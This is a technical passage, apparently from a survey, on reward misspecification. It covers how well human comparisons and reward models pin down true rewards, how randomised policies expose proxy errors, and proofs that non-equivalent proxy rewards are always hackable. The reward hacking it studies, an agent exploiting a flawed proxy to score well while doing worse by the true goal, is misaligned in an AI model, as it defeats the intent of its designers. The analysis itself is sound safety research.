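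The problem is worst when a task ends after one action. If the delivery robot worked for only one day, its owners' error-free answers would fit rewards of 10, 4 and 0 and rewards of 10, 7 and 0 equally well. Longer runs can reveal more, because a return adds up rewards from different days, and this sum can work like a gamble. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the main road for ever has a return of 40. Taking the canal path for four days and the hill track from then on has a return of 34.4, and five canal days raise it to 41.0. If the owners prefer the main road to the four-day plan and the five-day plan to the main road, t must lie between 0.344 and 0.410. The scanner gives the main road a return of 70 and so ranks it above both plans, which contradicts the owners' second answer.

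Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons of whole runs from the start leave at least the scale of the return and a constant shift undetermined. They don't establish whether other changes can also go undetected. Language-model training is closer to the one-day case, because people compare complete responses to the same prompt and aren't asked to compare one response with a sequence of others.

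Comparisons of lotteries, which are probability distributions over runs, remove the problem because they determine the return up to a positive affine transformation, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows. Designers rarely collect such comparisons, but simpler data can contain the same information if people sometimes make mistakes.

### Why mistakes can carry information

Suppose people are more likely to make a mistake when two runs are close in value. The usual formula, called Boltzmann noise, is

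P(a person picks run 1 over run 2) = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(G₁ − G₂)))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns and λ is a positive number that is higher for more reliable judges. Statisticians know the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is the standard basis for a reward model, a neural network that developers fit to human choices and then use as the proxy. Rearranging the formula gives

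log(P/(1 − P)) = λ(G₁ − G₂)

The left side is the log-odds of the choice, which designers can estimate by asking for the same comparison many times. The right side is proportional to the difference between the two returns. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses this identity to prove that, if people's choices follow the formula, the best-fitting score is the true reward.

In the one-day robot example with λ = 0.2, owners whose true values are 10, 4 and 0 pick the canal path over the main road 77 per cent of the time and the main road over the hill track 69 per cent of the time. With the scanner's values of 10, 7 and 0, these figures would be 65 and 80 per cent. Judges who never erred would make these choices 100 per cent of the time under either set of values. The log-odds under the true values are 1.2 and 0.8, from which we recover t = 0.8/(1.2 + 0.8) = 0.4 without needing to know λ, since it cancels.

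Noisy answers can contain more information than perfect ones, because the frequency of mistakes measures the gap between two outcomes, while a perfect judge gives the same answer whether the gap is tiny or enormous. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that with Boltzmann noise of a known λ and unlimited data, comparisons of stretches of a run determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Comparisons of whole runs determine the rewards up to potential shaping that shifts all returns equally.

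Telling a large gap from a larger one can require an enormous amount of data. With λ = 0.2, a judge picks the worse of two runs that differ by 50 points about once in 22,000 answers. If they differ by 100 points, it happens about once in 500 million. Ten thousand answers could not distinguish these gaps directly, although a chain of comparisons through outcomes in between might. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, real data sets typically contain a single comparison for each pair of responses. That is too few to estimate how often people would disagree about the pair.

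### When the noise model is wrong

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise". If people's mistakes follow another pattern, a method that assumes Boltzmann noise will infer distances that are not in the data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that such a method converges to the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

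The distances can be far wrong. Suppose the true values are 100, 10 and 0, so t is 0.1, and a labeller presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, however large the gap. The labeller then picks the better outcome with a probability of 0.9 in every comparison, so the log-odds are always ln 9, or about 2.20. To match these choices, the scores would need a gap of 2.20 between the best and worst outcomes, and also between the best and middle and between the middle and worst. No scores can do this, because the two smaller gaps must add up to the larger one, so the method can only fit the choices approximately.

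If all three pairs appear equally often, the two smaller gaps have the same size, d, by symmetry. The best fit satisfies σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.8, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so d ≈ 1.63. If the data contain only two of the three pairs, the scores can match the choices exactly.

| Pairs in the data | Gap from best to middle | Gap from middle to worst | Learned t′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.5 |
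| Best–middle and middle–worst | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.5 |
| Best–middle and best–worst | 2.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Best–worst and middle–worst | 0 | 2.20 | 1 |

The calculation doesn't use the true values, so any three outcomes in the same order would give the same table. With all three pairs in the data, the learned proxy ranks a sure 10 above a 30 per cent chance of 100, just as the logarithm did. Collecting more answers would only narrow the method's uncertainty around the wrong distances. Changing which pairs are in the data is enough to move t′ from one end of its range to the other, whereas under true Boltzmann noise any two of the three pairs would give the correct t.

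Some mismatches are less serious. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) compares Boltzmann noise with Gaussian noise, in which a judge's error follows a bell curve, and finds that the two nearly coincide once their noise levels match. If the mistakes of the one-day robot's owners follow a matched Gaussian curve and we wrongly assume Boltzmann noise, the comparisons with the hill track give a t of about 0.38 instead of 0.40. The button-presser's choices distort the distances far more because their frequency carries no information about the gap.

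Developers can also make the distances between scores meaningless by how they build a data set. Pukdee and colleagues consider data in which the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two different sources, as when a strong and a weak language model each write one answer. The Bradley–Terry model fits such data perfectly, and the score it learns for a response is the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is how often the strong model writes the response divided by how often the weak model does. A response that the strong model writes 20 per cent of the time and the weak model 2 per cent scores ln 10, or 2.3. If the strong model wrote it only 4 per cent of the time and the weak model still 2 per cent, it would score 0.7. Neither score depends on how much anyone values the response, so a good statistical fit does not show that the distances are meaningful.

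### How well reward models recover distances

Measuring the error directly requires a setting where the true gaps are known. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) built one in *ResponseRank*, using artificial objects that each had 20 numerical attributes and a true value computed from them. They trained small neural networks on 50 comparisons, then checked how well the predicted gaps between objects matched the true ones. Their measure is a correlation that equals 1 when the predicted gaps are perfect and 0 when they carry no information about the size of the true gaps. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change it. Some networks also learned from simulated response times, on the assumption that people answer faster when one option is much better.

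| How the simulated judge chooses | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Boltzmann noise, about 8% errors | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Drift-diffusion model of human decisions, about 8% errors | 0.50 | 0.56 |

A correlation of 0.53 means that the predicted gaps account for only about 28 per cent of the variation in the true ones. Answers with Boltzmann noise worked no better than error-free answers, which is unsurprising with 50 comparisons, since the theoretical advantage of noise depends on seeing the same pair many times. The networks learned something about distances even from error-free answers. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of neural networks, which give similar scores to similar objects, so that one comparison also constrains many others.

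Response times helped in the simulation but not on real comparisons of language-model responses, perhaps because the annotators were also answering other questions while being timed. Agreement between annotators worked better as a sign of a strong preference, and raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3 percentage points. But this test measures whether a model picks the right response, not whether it gets the distances between responses right, because nobody knows the true distances in real data.

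Whitfill and Slocum tested the consequences of wrong distances more directly, by asking labellers to choose between whole models. The two models in each case differed on only three prompts. Labellers compared the responses to each prompt, put a price on each improvement, and then said which model they preferred overall. A method that used the prices favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, against 83 per cent for a method that used only which responses the labellers chose. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the one that used prices was right 92 per cent of the time. In a separate simulation, an existing reward model served as the true reward. Training a language model on the exact differences in reward gave a 50 per cent higher average reward than training it only on which response was better. The benefit would probably be smaller with human labellers, because people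 can't report differences exactly.

For reward models already in use, the closest evidence concerns calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined models from RewardBench 2, which score four candidate responses to each prompt. The scores imply a probability that each response is the best. Models with well-calibrated probabilities also tended to pick the right response, but the correlation was imperfect. It was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that small errors in these tasks cause complete failure, which makes a model's confidence a weaker guide to whether a response is correct. Calibration is only indirect evidence about how well a model judges the gaps between outcomes, because doubling every score makes the implied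 probabilities more extreme, and may ruin calibration, without changing the ranking of any gamble.

Many tests of reward models can't detect when a proxy misjudges the gaps between outcomes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons and used a much larger reward model as the true reward. In their main test, they generated thousands of responses to a prompt and picked the one with the highest proxy reward. The best true reward they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same law held when Boltzmann noise reversed a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. Picking the top response depends only on the order of the proxy scores, so a proxy equal to the logarithm of a positive true reward would do as well on this test as the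 true reward itself.

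## Randomising at every step and choosing a policy once

An agent can randomise by mixing policies, which means drawing one policy at random at the start and following it throughout, or by mixing actions, which means drawing an action at random at every step. The delivery robot's true value is 50 whether it tosses a coin to choose between the canal path and the hill track every morning or only once, because every route brings it back to the depot by evening. In most tasks, though, an action also affects which states come next, so the two kinds of randomising can have different values.

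Mixing policies is easy to evaluate. If the agent follows π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its value is

λJ(π₁) + (1 − λ)J(π₂)

This is an ordinary average, and it holds for every reward function and every environment.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a hallway to show that mixing actions differs from mixing policies. They raise the point because a short proof that works for mixtures of policies doesn't carry over directly to mixtures of actions. An agent in the hallway can move left or right. If it mixes the policies "always go left" and "always go right", it picks a direction and keeps to it, but if it mixes their action probabilities, it chooses a direction independently at every step.

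Suppose the hallway is long and both probabilities are one half. After ten steps, the agent that chose once is ten places from where it started. The agent that chooses at every step is only about 2.5 places away on average, and a quarter of the time it is back at the start. It keeps to one direction in only one run in 512. An error in the proxy's rewards for revisiting the middle of the hallway would therefore greatly affect the second agent but not the first.

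### A two-step example

Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed 0.7 at the start, or make two choices between left and right. The state at the second choice records the first, so the agent can see what it chose. If the two choices match, it receives 1 under both rewards. If they differ, it receives 0.8 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. These values already include any discounting back to the start.

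Consider an agent that goes left with probability p at each step, whichever state it is in. Its choices match with probability

m = p² + (1 − p)²

so its proxy value is m and its true value is m + 0.8(1 − m). At p = ½, m is also ½, which gives a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 0.9.

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure payment | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Always left, or always right | 1 | 1 |
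| Toss a coin once and keep to that direction | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The agent that tosses once ranks above the sure payment under both rewards. The agent that tosses at each step ranks above the sure payment under the true reward but below it under the proxy. This can also happen with a biased coin, because the proxy's value for the mixture is below 0.7 whenever p is between about 0.184 and 0.816. For example, an agent that goes left 80 per cent of the time at each step has a true value of 0.936 but still ranks below the sure payment under the proxy.

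A designer could have found the fault without randomising by checking deterministic policies that are not in the table. Going left and then right, for example, is worth 0.8 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy, so the proxy misranks it against the sure payment. But this check does not reveal the fault if mismatched choices are worth 0.6 under the true reward instead of 0.8. Both rewards then rank every deterministic policy in the same order, with matching choices first, the sure payment second and mismatched choices last. They also rank the agent that tosses once in the same place. The agent that tosses at each step has a true value of 0.8 and a proxy value of 0.5, so the proxy still misranks it against the sure payment. In terms of indifference probabilities, the sure payment is as good as a 25 per cent chance of matching under the true reward and a 70 per cent chance under the proxy.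 Tossing at each step gives a 50 per cent chance, which is between the two.

### The policies nobody meant to include

When an agent tosses a coin at each step, half of its runs follow neither "always left" nor "always right", but we can still describe its behaviour as a mixture of deterministic policies if we include those that go left at some steps and right at others. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) proves this for tasks that run for a fixed number of steps. Before each run, the agent could draw an action for every combination of state and step, write the actions in a table, and look them up as it goes. It uses each entry at most once in a run, so drawing the actions in advance has the same effect as drawing them on the spot. A completed table is a deterministic policy, so the agent has drawn one such policy at the start, with a probability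 equal to the product of the probabilities of its actions.

In the two-step example there are four possible courses once the agent has declined the sure payment:

| Course | Chance if the agent tosses once | Chance if it tosses at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | ½ | ¼ |
| Right, right | ½ | ¼ |
| Left, right | 0 | ¼ |
| Right, left | 0 | ¼ |

The last two courses enter the mixture only because the agent tosses again. The proxy is wrong only about them, so tossing once never exposes the error. The number of extra policies grows quickly with the length of the task. If two policies choose different actions in each of 20 states, mixing their actions evenly gives positive weight to 2²⁰ deterministic policies, or just over a million, although the designer had only two in mind.

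### Recovering the action probabilities

Conversely, we can turn a mixture of policies into a single policy that draws its actions step by step and has the same visit counts. As before, dividing each visit count by the total for its state gives the action probabilities. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) shows that this works even if the agent draws a whole policy at the start of each run.

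For the agent that tosses once, the visit counts at the start are ½ for left and ½ for right, so each has probability ½. In the state that records a first move left, the counts are γ/2 for left and 0 for right, so the discount factor cancels and left has probability 1. In the other state, right has probability 1. The counterpart therefore tosses a coin at the first step and then repeats that first move. At a state the agent never reaches, the calculation would divide zero by zero, but the probabilities there are arbitrary and have no effect on value.

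The misranked policy averages the action probabilities separately in each state. This breaks the link between the two choices, so the policy differs from the mixture of policies. The counterpart keeps the link by using the state as a record of the first choice.

This depends on the agent being able to see the state. Suppose the two second-step states look the same and the agent has no memory. An agent that starts left half the time will then match half the time, whatever probability it uses at the second step, so no memoryless policy has the same visit counts as tossing once. Such a task is called a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Anderson and Montúfar (2026), in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, describe the cause as a coupling between decisions, because the agent must use the same action probabilities in states it can't tell apart. Testing the once-chosen mixture may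 therefore test behaviour that none of the agent's memoryless policies can produce.

### How value bends along a path of action mixtures

In a task with loops, mixing actions can change a policy's value even when it adds no unintended policies. Dadashi, Taïga and colleagues (2019), in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, give a minimal example. An agent can stay where it is for no reward or leave for a reward of 1, which ends the task. If it leaves with probability μ at each step, its value V satisfies

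V = μ × 1 + (1 − μ) × γV

because an agent that stays faces the same problem again one step later. Solving for V gives

V = μ / (1 − γ(1 − μ))

At γ = 0.9, this is far from a straight line:

| Probability of leaving | Value if drawn once at the start | Value if drawn at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

An agent that draws once and decides to stay will never leave, while one that draws at every step can still leave later. The earlier stay-or-leave example has the same loop but rewards staying, so the value of mixing actions was below the average there, rather than above it as it is here.

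An agent that decides once, with equal probability, to leave immediately or stay for ever has a visit count of 0.5 for leaving and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for staying. Dividing these counts in the same way gives a counterpart that leaves with probability 0.5/5.5, or one in eleven, at each step. At γ = 0.99 the probability would be one in 101. Laroche and colleagues point out that the counterpart depends on the discount factor, and that its individual runs differ from those of the original policy. Here, the original agent leaves at once or never, while the counterpart always leaves eventually. The two have the same value under every Markov reward, but they might score differently on a measure based on each run's total return. If a run passes only when its return is at least 0.8, the original agent passes half the time and its counterpart a quarter of the time.

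*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that value in any finite MDP is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, which gives the general form of curves like this one. The proof uses the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of the next state. Writing this equation for every state gives a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend linearly on the action probabilities. Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving such systems, expresses each state's value as one determinant divided by another, and determinants are polynomials in their entries. The denominator is never zero because γ is below 1.

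Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, link the complexity of the curve to the number of states where the two policies differ. If they differ in at most k states, the polynomials along the straight path between their action probabilities have degree at most k. When k is 1, the value is

J(π₀) + c × (J(π₁) − J(π₀))

where c is the probability λ of using π₁'s action, multiplied by the ratio of two visit counts for the state in question, the mixed policy's and π₁'s. In the loop at μ = ½, the mixed policy's count is 1/0.55 and that of always leaving is 1, so c is 0.91. The weight c doesn't depend on the reward, so changing a policy in a single state has the same effect as mixing the two original policies with different weights.

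The delivery robot example shows why the weights change. Suppose that getting stuck on the hill track takes nine days instead of one, and that the owners want to maximise the long-run average number of intact parcels per day. If the robot chooses once between the canal path and the hill track, with equal probability, its expected average is 5. If it tosses a coin each time it returns to the depot, it chooses each route equally often but spends 90 per cent of its days on the hill, so it averages 1. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* uses the same construction in a proof, with an agent that draws one of two policies each time it returns to a given state and follows it until the next return.

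Dadashi and colleagues prove that when two policies differ in only one state, value rises all the way from one to the other, falls all the way or stays constant, though not necessarily in a straight line. When the policies differ in several states, value can change direction along the path. In the two-step example, the proxy value along the path from "always right" to "always left" is 1 − 2p + 2p², which falls from 1 to 0.5 and then climbs back to 1. Evaluating only the two endpoints would not reveal this dip.

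### What to test when checking a proxy

Testing a proxy on the policies that went into a policy that randomises at each step does not show whether the proxy can be trusted for that policy. In the two-step example, the proxy would pass a test that scored "always left", "always right" and the sure payment under both rewards. Testing the once-chosen mixture as well would add nothing, because its value is the average of values the designer already has. Pooling test runs from several policies has the same limitation. Laroche and colleagues note, about training data, that runs collected with a series of policies have the same visit counts as an agent that draws one of those policies at random for each run.

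The two tests can also disagree in a task with a loop. If we add to the stay-or-leave example an action that ends the task and is worth 0.3 under the true reward and 0.6 under the proxy, both rewards rank leaving first, the new action second and staying for ever last. An agent that decides once, and leaves with probability 0.1, is worth 0.1 under both rewards, so the proxy correctly ranks it below the new action. An agent that leaves with probability 0.1 at each step is worth 0.53 under both, so it is better than the new action under the true reward but worse under the proxy. At a probability of 0.5, the proxy misranks the agent that decides once and correctly ranks the one that decides at each step. A proxy can therefore fail the test on the once-chosen mixture and still correctly rank the policy that the designer plans to use.

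Mixtures that choose a deterministic policy once, at the start, can reveal every reversal if the designer is free to choose which policies to mix. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for any policy and any d reward functions, some mixture of at most d + 1 deterministic policies has the same value under each of them. Their theorem covers tasks that end, under a condition that limits how long any policy can delay the end. In a finite discounted MDP, the same bound follows from the polytope of visit counts. For a true reward and a proxy, d is 2, so three deterministic policies are always enough. Two are enough in the two-step example, where an even mixture of "left, left" and "left, right" is worth 0.9 under the true reward and 0.5 under the proxy, the same as tossing a coin at each step. But a designer would have to know to include "left, right",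 and in a large task the policies that matter may be hard to find among millions.

It is usually simpler to run the policy that randomises at each step and score those runs under both rewards. A result for one set of action probabilities may not apply to another, because the value can change nonlinearly between them or even switch between rising and falling. The limit on the polynomials' degree helps when two policies differ in only a few states. If they differ in k states, exact values at 2k + 1 points on the path between them determine the whole curve. This requires seven points for three states and 201 for a hundred, and errors in values estimated from a limited number of runs could distort the curve badly.

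## Why randomised policies make some reversal unavoidable

Once policies may be randomised, improving a proxy can remove every reversal only if the proxy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions are either equivalent on that set or hackable, whatever the transition probabilities. A proxy that merely ignores some distinctions, like the household robot's proxy that left out the kitchen, is therefore hackable on such a set.

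A set of policies contains an open set if it contains some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. Changing that policy's action probabilities slightly, in any or all states, then gives another policy in the set. Such a policy must take every action with positive probability, because a probability of zero cannot be decreased. In the delivery robot's triangle of policies, any small disc in the interior is an open set. The three corners contain no such disc, and neither does an edge. The theorem applies to the set of all memoryless policies because that set does contain an open set, for instance around the policy that picks every action with equal probability.

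According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and "S′-redistribution". S′-redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps its average for each state and action. Potential shaping preserves the ranking for any potential function Φ because it lowers every policy's value by the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting states.

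With ten states and four actions, the function R(s, a) consists of 40 numbers. Scaling allows one degree of freedom and potential shaping allows ten, so the proxy must still match the true reward exactly in 29 independent respects. If each of the 40 numbers contains a little independent, continuously distributed error, the probability of an exact match is zero. The delivery robot's reward has three numbers and two degrees of freedom, so the proxy must match one remaining quantity, the indifference probability t.

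Some accounts overstate the theorem by leaving out equivalent rewards. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes it as proving that a true reward and a proxy can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and the abstract of Skalse and colleagues has similar wording. On that reading, a proxy that counted the delivery robot's intact parcels in pairs would be hackable, even though it would rank every policy correctly.

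### The short proof

Skalse and colleagues start with policies that may depend on the agent's whole history. An agent can then choose between policies at random at the start and remember its choice, so this set includes mixtures of policies.

Suppose that neither reward is trivial and the pair is unhackable. Then some policy is best under both rewards, namely one with the highest proxy value among the policies with the highest true value. Any policy with a higher proxy value would have a lower true value, so the two policies would form a reversal, which an unhackable pair does not allow. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst under both rewards.

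Suppose the agent follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the true and proxy values both rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum. For any other policy π, exactly one mixture has the same true value as π, at λ = α, and exactly one has the same proxy value, at λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ = (α + β)/2 is better than π under one reward and worse under the other. An unhackable pair has no such reversal, so α must equal β for every policy. Both rewards then rank policies by the same number, so the rewards are equivalent.

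α and β extend the indifference probabilities t and t′ from outcomes to policies. In the earlier example, with true values of 10, 1 and 0 and proxy values of 10, 9 and 0, the middle outcome has α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. The mixture halfway between these is an even gamble on the best and worst outcomes.

The proof still works if designers allow all memoryless policies and no others, because dividing how often the halfway mixture takes each action in a state by how often it visits that state gives a memoryless policy with the same values. A smaller set of policies may not include this one, so a proof that covers smaller sets must use a reversal between policies that are close together.

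### The proof for memoryless policies

Skalse and colleagues work with visit counts because value is linear in them. They first show that an open set of policies has an open set of visit counts. Every policy in an open set takes all actions with positive probability and so reaches every state. Dividing its visit counts therefore recovers its action probabilities, so no two of these policies share the same visit counts. The spaces of action probabilities and visit counts both have dimension |S|(|A| − 1). By a theorem of topology called invariance of domain, a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension sends open sets to open sets.

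Suppose two non-trivial rewards, one true and one proxy, are unhackable on a set of policies that contains an open set. The proof shows in three steps that any two policies π and π′ in the set with the same true value also have the same proxy value.

1. Choose a small ball of visit counts that all belong to policies in the set. Move the visit counts of π and π′ towards its centre, both by the same proportion, until they are inside the ball.
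2. Under each reward, the points that have the same value as the first moved point form a hyperplane, which is a line if the polytope has two dimensions. If the two hyperplanes differed, they would cross at that point and divide the ball into wedges. In one wedge the true value would be higher than at the crossing and the proxy value lower, which would be a reversal. The hyperplanes must therefore coincide.
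3. The move shrank the difference in value between the two policies by the same proportion under each reward. Since π and π′ tie under the true reward, so do the moved points, and both lie on the shared hyperplane. They therefore tie under the proxy too, and so do π and π′.

The same argument works with the rewards swapped, so both have exactly the same ties. They are therefore equivalent, because the rankings from two unhackable rewards can differ only where one reward ties two policies and the other ranks one above the other.

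The steps are easy to follow for a single choice among three actions with true rewards of 10, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 10, 9 and 0. Always taking the middle action has a true value of 1, and so does taking the best action 10 per cent of the time and the worst 90 per cent. Their proxy values are 9 and 1. Let the centre of the ball be the policy that picks each action a third of the time, and move both policies nine-tenths of the way towards it:

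| Policy | Best action | Middle action | Worst action | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always middle, moved | 30% | 40% | 30% | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| 10% best and 90% worst, moved | 31% | 30% | 39% | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| The same, with 1% shifted from worst to best | 32% | 30% | 38% | 3.5 | 5.9 |

The first two policies tie under the true reward but not under the proxy, so the two rewards' lines of equal value cross. A shift of one percentage point then produces a reversal, making the policy in the last row better than the one in the first row under the true reward but worse under the proxy. Moving the policies closer to the centre would give a reversal in a ball of any size, but the differences in value would shrink in proportion.

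### Nearly deterministic and nearly optimal policies

Designers might accept reversals among policies that behave very randomly, or that score so badly on the proxy that no competent training method would produce them. Skalse and colleagues therefore consider two smaller sets of policies. A policy is δ-deterministic if in every state it takes some action with a probability of at least δ, where δ is below 1. A policy is ε-suboptimal if its value is within ε of the highest possible. They show in Corollary 2 that Theorem 1 applies to both sets, however close δ is to 1 or ε to 0, because each set contains an open set.

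Suppose we change a deterministic policy so that it picks a random action on a small fraction of steps. If that fraction is below 1 − δ, the new policy and all policies close to it are δ-deterministic. (In the published proof, the fraction must be above δ, which appears to be a mistake.) The same change to an optimal policy lowers its value only slightly, so the new policy and those close to it remain ε-suboptimal.

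With the same three actions, the reversals look like this:

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle action | 1 | 9 |
| Middle action 90%, even gamble on best and worst 10% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Best action 90%, middle action 10% | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Best action 95%, worst action 5% | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The first two policies take the middle action at least 90 per cent of the time, yet the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. If the agent gambles on a fraction h of its choices, the true value is 1 + 4h and the proxy value is 9 − 4h, so for every h above zero the proxy wrongly ranks gambling below never gambling. At h = 1 per cent, choosing the policy with the higher proxy value loses 0.04 in true value. The proxy also misranks the last two policies, although both are within 1 of the best possible value under both rewards.

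If designers can restrict the policies to those within ε of the best true value, no reversal can lose more than ε in true value. But designers usually know only the proxy value, and restricting policies by that gives much weaker protection. Suppose one policy takes the best action 10 per cent of the time and the middle action otherwise. It has a proxy value of 9.1 but a true value of only 1.9. Another takes the best action 90.5 per cent of the time and the worst otherwise, and has a value of 9.05 under both rewards. Both policies are within 1 of the best proxy value, but choosing the first over the second loses 7.15 in true value.

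### A proof from gradients

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same theorem by examining how the two values change with the action probabilities. Each value is a ratio of polynomials in these probabilities, so it has a gradient, which points in the direction of fastest increase, at every policy that gives every action positive probability.

If the gradients of the true value and the proxy value point in different directions at some policy in the open set, there is a direction in which one value rises and the other falls. A small step forwards along it and a small step backwards give two policies that form a reversal. In the example with three actions, we can treat the probabilities of the best and middle actions as free and give the rest to the worst. The true gradient is then (10, 1) and the proxy gradient is (10, 9). The proof looks for a direction (x, y) in which the true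 value rises at rate 1 and the proxy value falls at rate 1:

10x + y = 1 and 10x + 9y = −1

The solution is x = 0.125 and y = −0.25. For every 0.25 of probability that the middle action loses, the best and worst actions each gain 0.125. This replaces the middle action with an even gamble between the two, as in the nearly deterministic example.

If the two gradients instead point the same way throughout the open set, the rewards are equivalent. The values of a ratio of polynomials on a small open set determine its values everywhere, so the gradients must point the same way at every policy that takes all actions with positive probability. Among these policies, those with the same true value form a connected set, so a path of constant true value joins any two of them. The proxy value is also constant along this path because its gradient is parallel to the true one. Policies that tie under one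 reward therefore tie under the other, and any increase in true value is also an increase in proxy value. By continuity, the result also holds for deterministic policies and others that never take some action.

### Wrong models of the environment

The gradient proof also covers an agent with the right reward but the wrong beliefs about what its actions do. Many agents plan with a world model, a learned approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models exploitable if some policy has a strictly higher value than another under one model and a strictly lower value under the other. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two transition models are exploitable unless they are equivalent or one of them gives every policy the same value.

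The three-step proof doesn't extend to this case because it places both rewards on a single polytope of visit counts. A different transition model gives the same policy different visit counts, and value isn't linear in the transition probabilities. The gradient proof compares the two values directly as functions of the action probabilities, so it doesn't need a shared polytope.

With the paper's tolerance, two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and both differences in value exceed ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ now stand for the error in the model: the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states. The models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no greater than the safe horizon

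H(ε, δ) = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With a tolerance ε of 1 and a model error δ of 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.909. Making the model ten times more accurate extends the horizon only to about 33 steps. A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 steps in the first case.

The formula comes from a known limit B on how much any policy's value can differ between the two models:

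B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), where h = 1/(1 − γ)

Suppose the true model ranks π above π′ by more than ε, and the wrong model ranks π′ above π by more than ε. Adding these differences shows that the errors in the two policies' values total more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so B must be greater than ε. The safe horizon is the value of h at which B equals ε.

An example in the paper shows that any longer horizon can be unsafe. An agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a second state, where it earns nothing from then on. One action is safe, the other causes a fall with probability δ, and the wrong model swaps the two. At δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the safe action is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the two models rank the actions in opposite orders, each by a margin of exactly 1. At a horizon of 100, the values are 100 and about 50. A one per cent error in the model can thus reverse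 a difference of half the maximum value if the agent plans far enough ahead.

The same addition limits how large a reversal wrong rewards can cause. If the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most c for every state and action, no policy's value is wrong by more than c/(1 − γ), so the proxy's margin and the true loss in a reversal cannot both exceed that amount. Designers can add a constant to the proxy to make c as small as possible. In the example with three actions, subtracting 4 from the proxy rewards of 10, 9 and 0 gives 6, 5 and −4, so every error is 4 in size. The limit for a single choice is then 4, which the even gamble reaches. The limit on the true loss alone, however small the proxy's margin, is twice as high. For this proxy it is 8, just above the loss of 7.9 at p = 0.89.

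### What a guaranteed reversal means in practice

Theorem 1 guarantees that some pair of policies is misranked, but not that either policy is deterministic. The pair in the three-step proof lies inside a small ball, where every policy is randomised. If designers allow all policies, however, some deterministic policy always forms a reversal with a randomised one. When the proxy misranks two deterministic policies, adding a little randomness to one of them preserves the reversal. When it misranks none, one deterministic policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. If α equalled β for every deterministic policy, the proxy value would be a positive affine function of the true value at every corner of the polytope, and therefore everywhere, so the rewards would be equivalent. So α and β must differ for at least one deterministic policy, which forms a reversal with the halfway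 mixture.

The loss from a reversal may be negligible. If the true values are 10, 1 and 0 and the proxy values are 10, 1.001 and 0, the pair is hackable because t (0.1) differs from t′ (0.1001). But choosing the middle outcome over a misranked gamble on the other two loses less than 0.001 in true value. Even a larger loss is not necessarily "detrimental", a term Marklund and colleagues reserve for results worse than deploying no agent.

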